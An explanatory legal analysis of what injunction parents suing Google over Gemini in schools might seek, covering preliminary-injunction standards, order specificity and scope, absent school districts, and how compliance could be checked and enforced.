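A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, possibly years from now. A preliminary injunction would protect the children while the case continued. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups asked for limits on the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could hurt whales. The Supreme Court ruled for the Navy and said a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The plaintiff must also show that they are likely to win, that the balance of hardships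 favours them and that the order would be in the public interest.

Press coverage of the suit doesn't mention a request for a preliminary injunction. The November policy is due to take effect in early 2027, so the parents may not have long if they want an order before then. If Google received a request on 1 December to skip formal delivery of the complaint and agreed, its first response would be due around 30 January. The new defaults could therefore arrive before Google has filed anything. Waiting a long time to request an injunction would also make it harder for the parents to argue their need is urgent.

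It would be a mistake for the parents to ask the judge to block the whole policy, because that would keep Google from turning Gemini off by default. They would do better to ask the judge to let the new defaults take effect but stop Google from withdrawing Search from schools that refuse its AI.

That narrower request also fits the usual purpose of a preliminary injunction, which is to keep things as they are until trial. Los Angeles Unified now has Google Search on pupils' devices without AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the order would preserve that arrangement. Removing Gemini from schools would be a change, which the Fifth Circuit is especially reluctant to allow before trial.

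The narrower request has a serious weakness, though. The parents would have to show that losing Search is likely to cause their children irreparable harm, but the school could use another search engine. They would instead need to show that their school would accept the AI to keep Search, and that the AI would then harm their children. A judge is unlikely to accept both predictions without evidence from the school.

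A plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction must normally deposit money or a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges in the Fifth Circuit can waive this requirement, and the parents would need a waiver if Google claimed large engineering costs. Unless the judge at least provisionally certifies a class, the order would probably cover only the 11 children.

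### How specific and how broad an order can be

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. The judge can't meet this requirement by referring to another document, such as the complaint. In *Scott v. Schedler* (2016), the Fifth Circuit threw out part of an order that told a Louisiana official to maintain his "policies, procedures, and directives" on voter registration, because the order didn't say what they were.

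An order to "eliminate Gemini" would have a similar problem, because Gemini is the name of an app, an assistant and the models behind AI Overviews, and Google could rename any of them. A judge could instead define the banned feature by what it does, for example by forbidding Google to show text written by a large language model to anyone signed in to a K-12 account. But that definition might also cover translations, captions and grammar suggestions, which the parents may not want to remove.

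An order to make Gemini "safe for children" would be too vague. The judge could require a minimum score on a specific test, but Gemini models have done badly on one child-safety test and very well on another, and no official pass mark exists. Google could also train Gemini to do well on the chosen test without making it much safer in real conversations. A more practical order would require Google to hire an independent tester, publish the results and fix particular failures, such as not giving a crisis hotline to a child who mentions suicide.

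The order also can't be broader than the wrong the parents prove. In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), Arizona prisoners sued over poor access to prison law libraries. The trial judge found only two prisoners whose legal cases had suffered, both because they couldn't read well enough. But he issued a detailed order covering library hours, staff training and research time in prisons across the state. The Supreme Court held that the order went too far because it addressed problems that had not injured anyone in the case.

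*Lewis* makes it harder for the parents to get Gemini removed from every product. If they prove only that AI Mode harmed a child, a judge couldn't easily justify removing Gemini Notebook. If they win only on failure to warn, the natural remedy is a better warning. To justify total removal, they would have to show that Gemini is dangerous to pupils wherever it appears, or that nothing less would work.

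Another reason the request to end the condition on Search is hard to justify is that none of the seven identified counts is an antitrust claim. The parents would have to present the condition as part of the design defect by arguing that Search is defective if schools can't turn off its AI, which would in effect repeat their request for an off switch.

Action by federal regulators could also end the case. In *Winzler v. Toyota* (2012), a Corolla owner sought a nationwide order requiring Toyota to tell owners about an engine defect and pay for repairs. Toyota then began a recall supervised by a federal safety agency, and the appeals court ended the case because an order would have added too little to the recall. The Federal Trade Commission hasn't announced any action over Gemini in schools, but a binding agreement between the agency and Google could have the same effect.

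### School districts outside the case

No school district is a party to the suit, although an order could change the software that thousands of them use. Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the parties to add an absent person if the court can't give complete relief without that person, or if that person claims an interest in the case that the outcome could damage. If the court can't add the person, it must consider whether to dismiss the case.

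The parents can rely on *Temple v. Synthes* (1990), in which a man sued the maker of a device that surgeons had fixed to his spine. Its screws had broken off inside his back. The lower courts dismissed his case because he hadn't included the doctor and the hospital, whom he was suing separately. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a plaintiff needn't sue everyone who may share the blame. Google therefore can't have the case dismissed just because schools may have been careless too.

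But the man in *Temple* wanted damages, which would have cost the hospital nothing. An order removing Gemini would take software away from districts that chose it, and some may have paid for versions that include it. Google could argue that those districts have a contract to protect. A Texas court probably has no power over districts in other states, so the parents couldn't solve the problem by adding every district to the suit.

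Dismissal is still unlikely. The second part of the rule protects someone who *claims* an interest, and no district is reported to have claimed one. A district that objected could ask to join the case or submit a brief, and the judge could limit the order to avoid damaging its interests. The absent districts are more likely to affect what the judge orders than whether the case continues.

### Total removal compared with a Search switch

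The differences between the parents' main request and the off switch affect every part of the judge's decision:

| Question | Remove Gemini | Give schools a switch for AI in Search |
|---|---|---|
| What harm must the parents prove? | Serious harm from Gemini across the education products | Serious harm from AI Overviews or AI Mode |
| What would Google lose? | The use of Gemini in schools | The cost of building and maintaining a setting |
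| Would it override schools? | Yes, including those that want Gemini | No |
| Can a judge describe it precisely? | With difficulty, because Google uses AI in many features | Yes, by naming the features to turn off |
| Could absent districts object? | Yes, if they would lose software they use | They would have little reason to |
| Which pupils would it protect? | All pupils the order covers | Only those whose schools use the switch |

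The switch is much easier to justify, and EconoTimes reports that the Google workers' union has asked for essentially the same thing. But it would not affect the Gemini app or Gemini in Classroom. If AI in Search had harmed a child whose school wanted to keep the feature, a judge might add a parental opt-out, which would protect that child without taking the AI away from classmates.

A judge would also need a way to check that Google was obeying the order. If the order required total removal, an inspector could sign in with test accounts set up as pupils of different ages and look for Gemini in each product. The first check would be simple, but Google updates its software constantly, so the inspector would have to repeat the tests after every major update. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's technology chief, described the recent changes as "a deeper embedding of AI into the education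 suite". The two sides would argue about whether each new feature counted as Gemini.

Testing a switch would take fewer steps. The inspector would search with the switch on and off, confirm that AI Overviews and AI Mode disappeared when they should, and check that an update hadn't turned them back on. The inspector would also have to check that the ordinary results remained as good as before, since Google could discourage schools from using the switch by letting Search get worse. Parental consent would be harder to check. Google would need a record for each child showing that a real parent had agreed, perhaps through a signed form or an identity check, and would have to collect more information about families to create those records.

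Judges can appoint experts to do this work. After Epic's victory, Judge James Donato set up a three-person technical committee to help resolve disputes over his order on Google's app store. Epic and Google each chose one member, and those two chose the third. A similar committee could test school accounts and hear complaints from administrators.

If Google disobeyed the order, the judge could hold it in contempt and fine it daily until it complied. But the Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a court should not hold someone in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited what they did. Google could use any ambiguity about what counts as Gemini to avoid a fine. It would have a much weaker argument if the order required a switch to turn off AI Overviews and the switch didn't work.
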